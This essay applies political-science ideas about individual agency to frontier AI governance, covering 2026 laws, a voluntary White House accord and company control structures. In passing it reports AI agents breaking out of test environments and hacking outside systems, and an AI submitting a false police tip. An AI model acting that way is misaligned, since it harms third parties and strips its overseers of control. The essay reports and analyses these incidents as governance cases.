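# Does frontier AI development depend unusually on a few individuals?

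## What it means for an outcome to depend on individuals

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. There are only a few such companies. Each has a chief executive, a board with some power to dismiss that person, and a layer of senior researchers, and each deals with government officials who can buy its products, regulate it or restrict it. The people in these posts may shape what happens, or they may mostly do what their situation requires. Historians and political scientists have long had a similar dispute over how much of a war, a revolution or a constitution to attribute to particular people, and they have developed some tools for arguing about it more carefully.

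Suppose one of the leading AI companies had begun 2026 with a different chief executive. Would it have trained and released the same models in the same months? Would it have let the same outsiders inspect them, spent as much on safety research, and signed the same government contracts? Would any differences still be visible in 2031? Answering one of these questions does not settle the rest. The other chief executive might have made the same choices because investors and competitors left no room for different ones. They might have chosen differently to no effect, because a rival did the same thing a few weeks later. Or their choice might have had an effect until a successor reversed it.

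Agent-sensitivity is how much an outcome would change if someone else held a given post, or if the person holding it chose differently. It comes in degrees and is specific to a particular outcome. The claim that AI depends "unusually" on a few individuals also implies that replacing people in comparable posts at a carmaker or a bank would change less.

### Whether someone else would have done the same

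The distinction between the person and the action comes from Fred Greenstein's *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), an article that defended the study of political leaders' characters against colleagues who preferred impersonal explanations. Action dispensability is whether the outcome would have happened without the action, and actor dispensability is whether anyone else in the same post would have acted the same way. One can hold without the other. A finance minister who repays a government bond on time prevents a default, so the action matters, but almost any finance minister would repay it. A chief executive who renames the company on a whim does something nobody else would have done, but it usually has little effect.

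In a footnote, Greenstein conceded that "actor dispensability" is slightly misnamed, because it concerns the actor's personal characteristics. In the same note he suggested, as a rough test, imagining how the other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances. For a chief executive, the relevant available actor is the person who would plausibly have held the post otherwise. At an AI company that is probably a co-founder, a senior officer or an outsider whom the same board would have picked, and such people tend to share the company's beliefs about what AI is and why it should be built. Comparing the actual chief executive with a prominent critic of the industry gives a far larger difference, but it is the wrong comparison because the board would not have appointed the critic.

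Greenstein argues that the effect of a person's action depends on how far the environment allows rearrangement, where the person stands in it, and how skilled they are. A single defector can bring down a government with a parliamentary majority of one, but not one with a majority of a hundred. A defector who is also party treasurer has a better position, and one who can persuade others to follow has skill. Greenstein also points out that showing somebody reshaped an environment does not establish that it was malleable. The reshaping is what needs explaining, so the evidence of malleability has to be separate. For the same reason, a chief executive's success in getting their way does not prove that an AI company's situation was open, although it is commonly used as proof.

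The constraints on a person at one moment understate what that person has done, because a skilled actor can make their surroundings more or less stable. For example, a founder who negotiated control over the board years ago helped create the conditions in which they now seem so free. Management researchers study this present-day freedom as managerial discretion, the range of choices open to an executive before somebody steps in.

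Greenstein expected personality to affect behavior most in new and loosely defined situations, which offer few familiar cues about what a person in a given post is supposed to do. He cited Robert Lane and David Sears, who wrote that irrational opinions flourish where the subject of the opinion is vague, the issue remote, the consequences of acting hard to assess and the terms of debate abstract. Lane and Sears were writing about how people form opinions, but Greenstein thought the same features generally marked situations in which people differ for personal reasons. A decision now about whether a model that nobody has yet trained will be too dangerous to release has nearly all of these features. Two chief executives would therefore probably reason differently about it, though the difference might not matter to anyone outside the company.

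### Periods in which choices count for more

Greenstein's tools apply to any moment, whereas scholars in historical institutionalism study whether some moments are special. This school of political science explains present institutions by events far back in their past, and its central term is the critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines this as a relatively short period in which choices are much more likely to affect a later outcome than choices made before or after. Most later writers use or dispute this definition. During a critical juncture, the economic, cultural, ideological and organisational influences on decision-makers weaken, so powerful people have more options and their choices have larger consequences.

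"Relatively short" means short compared with what follows. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the next year. The longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints return or new ones form, limiting people's freedom to act. Anyone who calls the whole of the 2020s a critical juncture for AI therefore has to name a result that will outlast the decade many times over and explain why the constraints stayed loose for ten years.

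Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that researchers state their unit of analysis, the particular institution for which the period is critical. A political upheaval may leave many institutions unchanged, and a single institution can face a crisis in an otherwise quiet year. In AI, the unit might be one company's charter, the safety practices of the industry, a country's law or the balance of power between states. A frantic week in a boardroom could be critical for the charter without affecting when some company or other reaches a given capability.

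They argue that a period can be critical even if nothing changed, as long as people seriously considered a different course, could have taken it and narrowly rejected it. A researcher who collects only the cases that ended in change has nothing to compare them with, and will misjudge which decisions caused the change. For AI, this means the evidence should include both the releases that a company cancelled and those it almost cancelled, provided that the records show how close the decision was.

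A cause can build up over many years until it crosses a threshold and produces a sudden change. Capoccia and Kelemen treat this as a tipping point rather than a critical juncture, because the change was becoming more likely all along and no short period gave anyone special influence over it. If growing computing power and investment bring about advanced AI in this way, its sudden arrival would not be evidence that the people in charge that year mattered.

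They also don't accept the view they found in economics that junctures result mostly from many tiny accidents. The economist Brian Arthur had illustrated it with drivers on an island who happen to favour one side of the road until everybody else does the same. But some people's decisions matter more than others', even about traffic. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard across much of Europe.

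The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is the rise in the outcome's probability from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level afterwards. Temporal leverage is how long the juncture's effect lasts compared with the juncture itself. Their formula discounts the probability jump for the uncertainty that remains after the juncture, then multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two durations. They compare a decision made years in advance that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 with one made hours before the event that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first rise is ten times as large as the second. After the discount it is still about seven times as large, and the longer duration of its effect then widens the gap again. They offer the formula to make explicit what people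 already do when they argue about which decision was decisive, and do not want historians to calculate scores with it.

One of their own examples illustrates the measures with January 1933, when, according to the historian Henry Turner, about a dozen men in the German political establishment settled who would be chancellor. A return to full democracy was already out of reach, but Turner concluded from the documents that these men were free to follow their own inclinations, and that other decisions could plausibly have produced a military regime instead of Hitler's. These conclusions answer Greenstein's two questions for that month. Hitler's regime lasted twelve years, 144 times as long as the one-month juncture.

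The other case may be a better guide to AI. The Treaty of Rome, which founded what became the European Union, let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested this clause, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effect. It brought the court the cases it used to build something like a federal constitution. Capoccia and Kelemen count the clause as a critical juncture, but not the court's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, which held that European law gives individuals rights in national courts and overrides national statutes. The later legal order needed those doctrines, but the court had a standing interest in extending its power and a steady flow of cases, so if it had not made the rulings then, it might well have made them later.

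People who think that AI will develop in much the same way whoever runs the companies are in effect comparing it to the rulings, where the motive is constant, opportunities recur, and a missed step is taken a little later. The extreme form of this view is technological determinism, which holds that technology follows its own course. The customs official shows that job titles can be a poor guide to who has influence.

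### Loose constraints and what people do with them

A new situation with few rules does not by itself mean that individuals decide the outcome. *What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on choice or chance, from productive conditions, which operate while the constraints are loose and make one case turn out differently from another. The divergence fades unless it is reinforced after the juncture closes. The absence of a law on frontier AI is a permissive condition, and it produces no outcome by itself. The productive condition might be a chief executive's convictions, but it might also be one company's larger supply of capital or chips, in which case the juncture is real but the outcome does not depend on the individual.

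Soifer takes no side on how often a person's choice produces the outcome. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, a later survey of the field, calls him agnostic and groups him with writers who give most of the credit to conditions that existed beforehand. These writers argue that countries diverge after a shared shock because they already differed. Capoccia replies that favourable conditions often go unused until somebody mobilises them, and cites Thomas Ertman's study of the British Reform Act of 1832. Demand for parliamentary reform had risen and fallen since the mid-eighteenth century without producing it. In Ertman's account, the reforms of 1827 to 1835, of which the act was the most important, resulted from a series of decisions by a small number of politicians in those years.

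Scholars also disagree about how to define a critical juncture. Collier and Munck (2022), in the *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, report that some scholars include free choice in the definition, while several contributors to their own book argue against doing so. For them, the core of the idea is a large, rapid change that leaves a lasting legacy, and how much freedom actors had is a question to answer case by case. That usage seems safer here, because if the definition includes free choice, calling the present a critical juncture for AI assumes that actors have it.

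### A rough product

These ideas fit together in a simple multiplication. For one decision and one outcome,

*agent-sensitivity = chance that the likely replacement would choose differently × change that the choice makes in the probability of the outcome × persistence*

Persistence is the share of the decision's effect that remains at a later date of interest. The change in probability has to refer to a time soon after the decision, so that persistence isn't counted twice. The idea of persistence comes from work on critical junctures, which studies old decisions because their effects persist. Actor dispensability governs the chance of a different choice, and action dispensability governs the change in probability. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, by García-Montoya and Mahoney, presents an idea close to the first part of this framework. It defines a "critical event" as one that is both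 contingent and causally important, and measures contingency as the share of possible worlds in which the event fails to happen.

In this invented example, a chief executive has sole authority to release her company's best model, and she gives a committee of outsiders the power to block releases. If she had not held the post, the company's president would have. People who know him think there is a 40 per cent chance that he would have kept the authority. The outcome of interest is that outsiders hold a binding veto over releases at most leading AI companies. Her move puts pressure on rivals to copy it, so the chance of this outcome a year later is 30 per cent, when it would have been 10 per cent without the move. By 2031, half of that effect remains.

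The product is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.04, so having her in the post instead of the president raises the probability of the outcome in 2031 by four percentage points. A large product is hard to get because none of the three quantities can normally exceed one, which keeps the product from being larger than the smallest of them. Even if the president is a very different sort of person, the effect is small if the rivals would have ignored the decision. Four points is still a large effect for one person's character to have on the governance of a whole industry, and most chief executives in most industries presumably have a much smaller one.

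The multiplication gives the size of an influence but not whether the influence was for the better. It also treats a decision as a yes or no, when the president might have set up a weaker committee, or set up the same one and run it badly, so it leaves out Greenstein's element of skill. And it takes decisions one at a time. A leader who never makes a dramatic choice may still shift a company through hundreds of appointments and small refusals, and if several people can each block something, the outcome may depend heavily on the group but hardly at all on any one of them. Some outcomes are ones that nobody intended. Capoccia cites Stathis Kalyvas's work on the Christian parties of Western Europe, which neither the Catholic Church nor conservative politicians wanted but which their manoeuvres against liberal governments created.

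A more serious difficulty is that the quantities are not independent. Capoccia draws on research by Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo into weak institutions, where formal rules change often or go unenforced. People there do not invest in arrangements that they expect to disappear, so the next person can easily overturn them. Loose rules may therefore give a leader more choice but make whatever the leader chooses less lasting. The invented committee has this problem, because if no law stopped the chief executive from creating it, her successor may be just as free to abolish it.

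Some choices in AI might also last because they become part of the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios in the debate on existential risk from AI, uses the phrase "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave durable traces. Its examples include alignment procedures, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and the hierarchies that settle whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The mechanism is plausible, since companies build on their earlier methods and customers adapt to them, but that is weak evidence of how long such effects last. Nobody has measured their persistence the way historians can trace a treaty clause over fifty years, and a company that retrains its models every few months has frequent chances to reverse its earlier choices.

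### Four outcomes

The chance of a different choice is a property of the decision, but the change in probability and its persistence depend on which outcome is being considered. For AI, people tend to lump together at least four outcomes: whether advanced AI arrives at all, when it arrives, how safely it arrives, and who controls it.

In the same committee example, the decision would have almost no effect on whether advanced AI exists by 2050. The numbers are still invented. The chance that the president would have acted differently remains 0.4, but the change in probability falls to perhaps 0.001, because many groups in several countries are pursuing the same thing. The product is about 0.0004. Some individuals may be able to alter whether AI arrives, but that would take something much larger than one company's decision, such as an enforced agreement between governments.

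Individuals have somewhat more influence over timing. A leading company can delay the most advanced systems by slowing down, but if nobody else slows down, the delay is roughly limited to the time the next developer needs to catch up. How safely AI arrives depends partly on executives at particular companies, who decide which tests to run and which warnings to act on, so another person in the same job might do noticeably better or worse. But even if one company is careful, its rivals may not be, and harm from just one of them could be enough to make the overall outcome bad.

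Agent-sensitivity could be highest for the question of who controls powerful AI systems. This is trivially true if one person has the final say over a system, because replacing that person changes who controls it. The more interesting possibility is that a few decisions determine whether control goes to a single executive, a board, a government, or a body answerable to a wider public. A rival that builds an equally capable model a few months later can make up for one company's delay, but it does not restore a veto that the company's board gave away. The effects of decisions about control may also last longer, since people who gain control of something valuable can generally use it to keep that control.

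## Whether weak rules and lack of precedent leave room for choice

Frontier AI in late 2026 came close to what Greenstein called a new and loosely defined situation, although California and the European Union had binding rules for the companies that built the most capable models. Most of those rules governed what a company had to write down, publish or report. They placed few limits on when a company could train a new model, start using it internally, or release it.

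### The rules in force in late 2026

The main American statute is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a developer must publish a framework for handling the risks of its frontier models, post a report before making a new model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must cover risks such as weapon creation, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have 15 days to report an incident and must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

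SB 53 requires a company to post a report before it releases a model, but it does not forbid any release or require an official to approve the model. A company also does not need permission to train a model and does not have to announce that it has started. For internal use, the only requirement mentioned in the legislative digest on CalMatters' website is that the company send a summary of its risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services.

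The law's nearest thing to a prohibition is its requirement that a large developer follow its own published framework. A company that promises in its framework to withhold models above some level of risk can face civil penalties for releasing one. But the company writes the framework and may change it as long as it publishes the change and gives reasons, so the rule's strictness depends on who runs the company. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. California is still working out how to apply the law, and Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

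California nearly had a stricter law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to take such narrowly rejected alternatives into account. Newsom's veto is part of the reason AI executives had so few legal constraints two years later.

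New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July 2026.

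Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, although the three states have prepared for one. A developer can meet some of its state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. On his first day in office in 2025, President Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that placed requirements on developers. He signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that created a federal review of frontier models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the review as voluntary.

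The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. For the most powerful models, they must also run safety tests, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the Union's executive body, could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). SB 53 includes no similar power to restrict market access.

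Even so, a company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, training and much internal use fall outside the Act. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, so it may disagree with those lawyers.

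An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed a different set of duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the safety components of medical devices, now begin on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The delay helps companies that build and sell those systems, but it makes little difference to an executive deciding whether to train or release a general-purpose model, because the Commission's powers over those models began in August as planned. The Act's outright bans also apply to particular uses of AI, not to the development of more capable models.

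### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The American government responded with a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general). On September 29 Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies for lunch and signed the accord with six of them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a keynote at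 a company event that day.

The text is about a page long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly all of it. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits". It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards. They add that it may make sense to turn the steps into law at some point, and that they will carry them out regardless.

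The four layers specify no capability at which a company must halt training and no test result that must delay a release. A company could carry out all four in good faith and still train and release every model on its planned dates, provided its own board accepted how it dealt with the auditors' findings.

Trump called the pact "morally binding" while arguing to reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He had resisted calls for new safety rules. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) quotes him saying "It's almost like a constitution, in a way", because such important people had signed it and he had signed it as president. "Morally binding" seems to mean that the executives gave their word in public and are held to the pact by that word. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei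 told reporters the pact was only "a start".

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino points out. TechSpot found no mention of repercussions for a company that breaks it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In the commentary *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) observes that no public authority receives the reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for violators but did not say what they would be.

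A law is supposed to make people of different character behave in roughly the same way. A promise that rests on conscience and reputation constrains a scrupulous executive more than an unscrupulous one. The Accord may still have some effect, because staff, journalists and customers can now hold the companies to a public text. But it leaves more to the individual signer's discretion than a statute with the same four layers would.

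### A decision that no rule settled

Some months before July 2026, OpenAI's management had to decide how closely to monitor new models during testing. According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Görgen, employees warned that the monitoring was inadequate and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models. The employees identified Brockman as the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

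In an older industry, much of the answer would have come from outside the company. A firm that wants to test a new drug on patients needs a regulator's permission and has to follow a protocol that the regulator has seen. Doctors know from decades of earlier trials what can go wrong. A manager who wanted to save time by monitoring patients less closely would have to break the protocol, and colleagues could prove the breach.

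OpenAI's managers had much more latitude. SB 53 required the company to publish a framework and follow it, but set no standard for monitoring a model under test. The European rules may not apply to testing at all. The worried employees could also point to few if any earlier cases in which a company's agents had broken out of a test and attacked somebody else's computers. Their warning was therefore a forecast, which a manager could discount without contradicting any established fact or professional standard. Managers had to weigh an uncertain harm against a known deadline, and people differ a great deal in how they do that. Nobody invoked ordinary law until after the damage, when a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking statute.

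So far this supports the view that loose rules and missing precedent leave room for individuals. But employees were reportedly told that the reason was the release schedule, and an AI company considers its competitors when it sets its schedule. If someone else had made the decision, it would probably have been another senior person at OpenAI with the same deadline. Perhaps that person would have found more staff for monitoring or accepted a two-week delay, but quite possibly nearly anyone in the job would have gone ahead. The missing rule made a different choice lawful, but it doesn't show that one was likely.

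### Whether weak rules free anyone

The objection to applying Greenstein's expectation to companies is that law is only one of the limits on an executive. If the law pushes towards caution and the market towards speed, removing the law leaves the market pressure unopposed. Executives then have more legal options, but those who choose the cautious ones lose customers or their jobs, so those who remain make similar choices. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions about AI, and writes in the same paragraph that financial and political incentives all point them towards acceleration. Both can be true, but the shared incentives make it matter less who those people are.

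A common rule can even give people something they could not choose alone. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a well-known example in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Ice hockey players went without helmets because wearing one put a player at a disadvantage, yet many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. An AI executive who would like to test for longer may be in the same position. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls the race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation that would bind his own company and the others. His request fits Schelling's example, although a leading company can also favour regulation because its smaller rivals would find it harder to comply.

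American law makes it harder to get such a rule by agreement. Any company may speed up on its own, but companies that agree to slow down together risk prosecution under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that restrict trade. Austin reports that the AI companies call this the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety, and that Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Austin thinks the Accord's clause about regular meetings looks like a soft antitrust waiver, which the administration could honour for cooperation it likes and withdraw for cooperation it does not. The rules on slowing down together are therefore not weak, and most of the room for choice lies with the officials who decide when to enforce them.

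A good reply to the objection is that rules also make leaders more alike. A minimum standard forces the careless to do some of what the careful would have done anyway. An invented example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose that either of two people could run an AI company. Left to themselves, the careful one would test a new model for 12 weeks and the careless one for two. The law, if there is one, requires every company to test for at least eight weeks. In some cases the company also has a fast rival, which tests only for as long as the law requires, or for two weeks if there is no law. The board will then dismiss any chief executive who tests for more than two weeks longer than the rival.

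| Situation | Careful executive | Careless executive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, no rule | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| No rival, eight-week minimum | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Fast rival, no rule | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Fast rival, eight-week minimum | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |

Greenstein's expectation holds when there is no rival, since abolishing the rule widens the difference between the two executives' testing times from four weeks to ten. With a fast rival, abolishing the rule leaves the difference unchanged, and both executives test for six weeks less. The careful executive has good reason to want the rule, since it gets her ten of the 12 weeks she would like instead of four. But it does not make her more influential, because her careless counterpart would test for almost as long under the same rule. She has influence in this case by helping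 to bring the rule about. If the law also fixed the exact length of the tests, or let a regulator choose the release date, the difference would fall to zero.

The numbers depend on a board that enforces the two-week limit without exception, and real boards are probably more forgiving. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is even partly true, competition leaves some room for choice. He also argues that a careful company can change what its rivals do. He says he asks people who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In the example, this would mean persuading the fast rival to test for longer. This is Amodei's account of his own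 strategy, so judging how strong competitive pressure is in practice requires evidence from outside the company.

Altman's public statements suggest that leaders under the same rules do differ somewhat. Austin quotes him contrasting OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails with Anthropic's, and arguing that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Leaders who state different values do not always act differently, but they would have less room to do so if rules prescribed the guardrails.

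### Which decisions weak rules open up

Weak rules increase the influence of individual decision-makers most where the law is silent and competitors exert little pressure either way. How a company reports its own accidents is one such decision. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal, and according to Görgen it told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents that omitted the case. A quicker and fuller report would probably have embarrassed the company but would not have set it back by months, so a different person could have made one without much resistance.

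The same goes for which outside inspectors a company chooses and how much access they get. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators employee-like access when no law required it. The same is true of what a company promises in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, and of how much power the Accord's board committee really has. A chief executive could fill that committee with people willing to delay a release, or with people who will read the reports and do nothing about them. These decisions mainly affect how safely AI arrives and who controls it.

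Weak rules probably lower agent-sensitivity, or leave it about the same, in decisions about how long to test a model and when to release it. Delay is expensive and rivals notice it, so without a minimum standard for all companies, even a cautious executive tends to stay near the pace of the fastest competitor. Decisions about when to train the next model are similar. The effect on internal use is less clear. Executives have freedom there because the law requires little more than confidential summaries and outsiders see almost nothing, but they also face competitive pressure, since a company that uses its best model for its own research sooner than its rivals may gain a good deal.

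Executives can quickly lose whatever freedom they have. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials he had appointed after the Accord, then announced that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" for companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call this a striking assertion of federal authority, coming only weeks after the president had endorsed voluntary oversight.

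## Who holds the deciding votes in frontier AI companies

When the law leaves a decision to a company, the company's constitution determines who can make it and who can overrule them. Shareholders ordinarily elect a board of directors, which appoints, supervises and dismisses the chief executive. Founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes, which lets them elect the directors who supervise them.

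### Six companies

Elon Musk has the firmest control of any frontier AI executive. His company xAI is now the AI division of SpaceX, and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported just before SpaceX went public that he would be its chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82 per cent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to the trading platform Webull. If his board dismissed him, either man could vote out the directors and have their successors reappoint him. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is private and discloses little, but company records that journalists examined in early 2025 showed that its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it. A founder's choices can also last longer at these three companies than elsewhere, because no board can install a successor to reverse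 them.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, has no such protection. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of its votes, though neither has a majority alone. If they agree, they can replace the board, which can then replace Pichai. Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, answers to Pichai.

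OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, works under directors whom a non-profit selects. In October 2025, the company turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two bodies are less separate than their formal structure suggests.

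| Company | Chief executive | Who can remove the chief executive | Can the chief executive block removal alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A board of seven; a trust elects four members and the founders can elect the other three | No |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | A board whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes | No |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Alphabet's board; Page and Brin together have a majority of shareholder votes | No |
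| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg has about 60% of shareholder votes | Yes |
| SpaceX (AI division) | Elon Musk | The board, but Musk has more than 82% of shareholder votes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Liang, as controlling owner | Yes |

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq in November 2026 with five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each. One is the Class F share, which belongs to a company that seven of the founders own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to register the sale. The ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 per cent, however many Anthropic issues. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock after the flotation, but Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After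 the IPO* that their class of shares has no vote on general matters.

Dario Amodei owns the founders' share jointly with his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Any four of the seven decide how to vote it, so the siblings need two of the other five. If no four agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so outside shareholders gain real influence only when the founders are deadlocked. The founders can give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and keep this power, which ends only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the arrangement for 90 days.

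The general vote fills only three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes the other four directors through a single Class T share. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who designed the trust, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain this power over time. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust has places for five trustees and had four in late October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

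Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board that includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq would normally require all members of such a committee to be independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's control over the board.

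The four directors the trust elects could dismiss Amodei against the founders' wishes, which nobody could do to Musk. Amodei might well remain a director, since the founders would still elect three. If the trustees also choose directors by majority vote, three people could in principle change enough of the board to replace the chief executive.

Directors elected by the trust have not always made up a majority of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, found in early October that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left a board of six, three of whom the trust had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but probably not in a vote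 on whether to delay a model.

Accounts differ on who can override the trust. Before the IPO, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, according to a legal paper that Fortune (2026) described. The pseudonymous post found no such mechanism in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the newer filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold their own class of stock, with votes on a few specified matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is weakest in the most important case, when the trustees remove a chief executive whom both founders and employees support, because the two groups are most likely to unite then.

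### One decider and nine

Small numbers matter because a single decision-maker's peculiarities pass straight into the decision, whereas those of a group partly cancel. Imagine that a company has to choose how many weeks to test a new model. The people who might plausibly have a say would on average choose eight weeks, but their individual judgements vary, with a standard deviation of three weeks. If *n* of them judge independently and the company takes the average, then

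*variance of the decision = σ² / n*

where σ is the standard deviation of one person's judgement. With one decider the variance is 9 and the standard deviation three weeks. With nine deciders the variance is 1 and the standard deviation one week. If the judgements follow a bell curve, a sole decider ends up more than three weeks away from the eight-week average about one time in three, and a group of nine about one time in 370.

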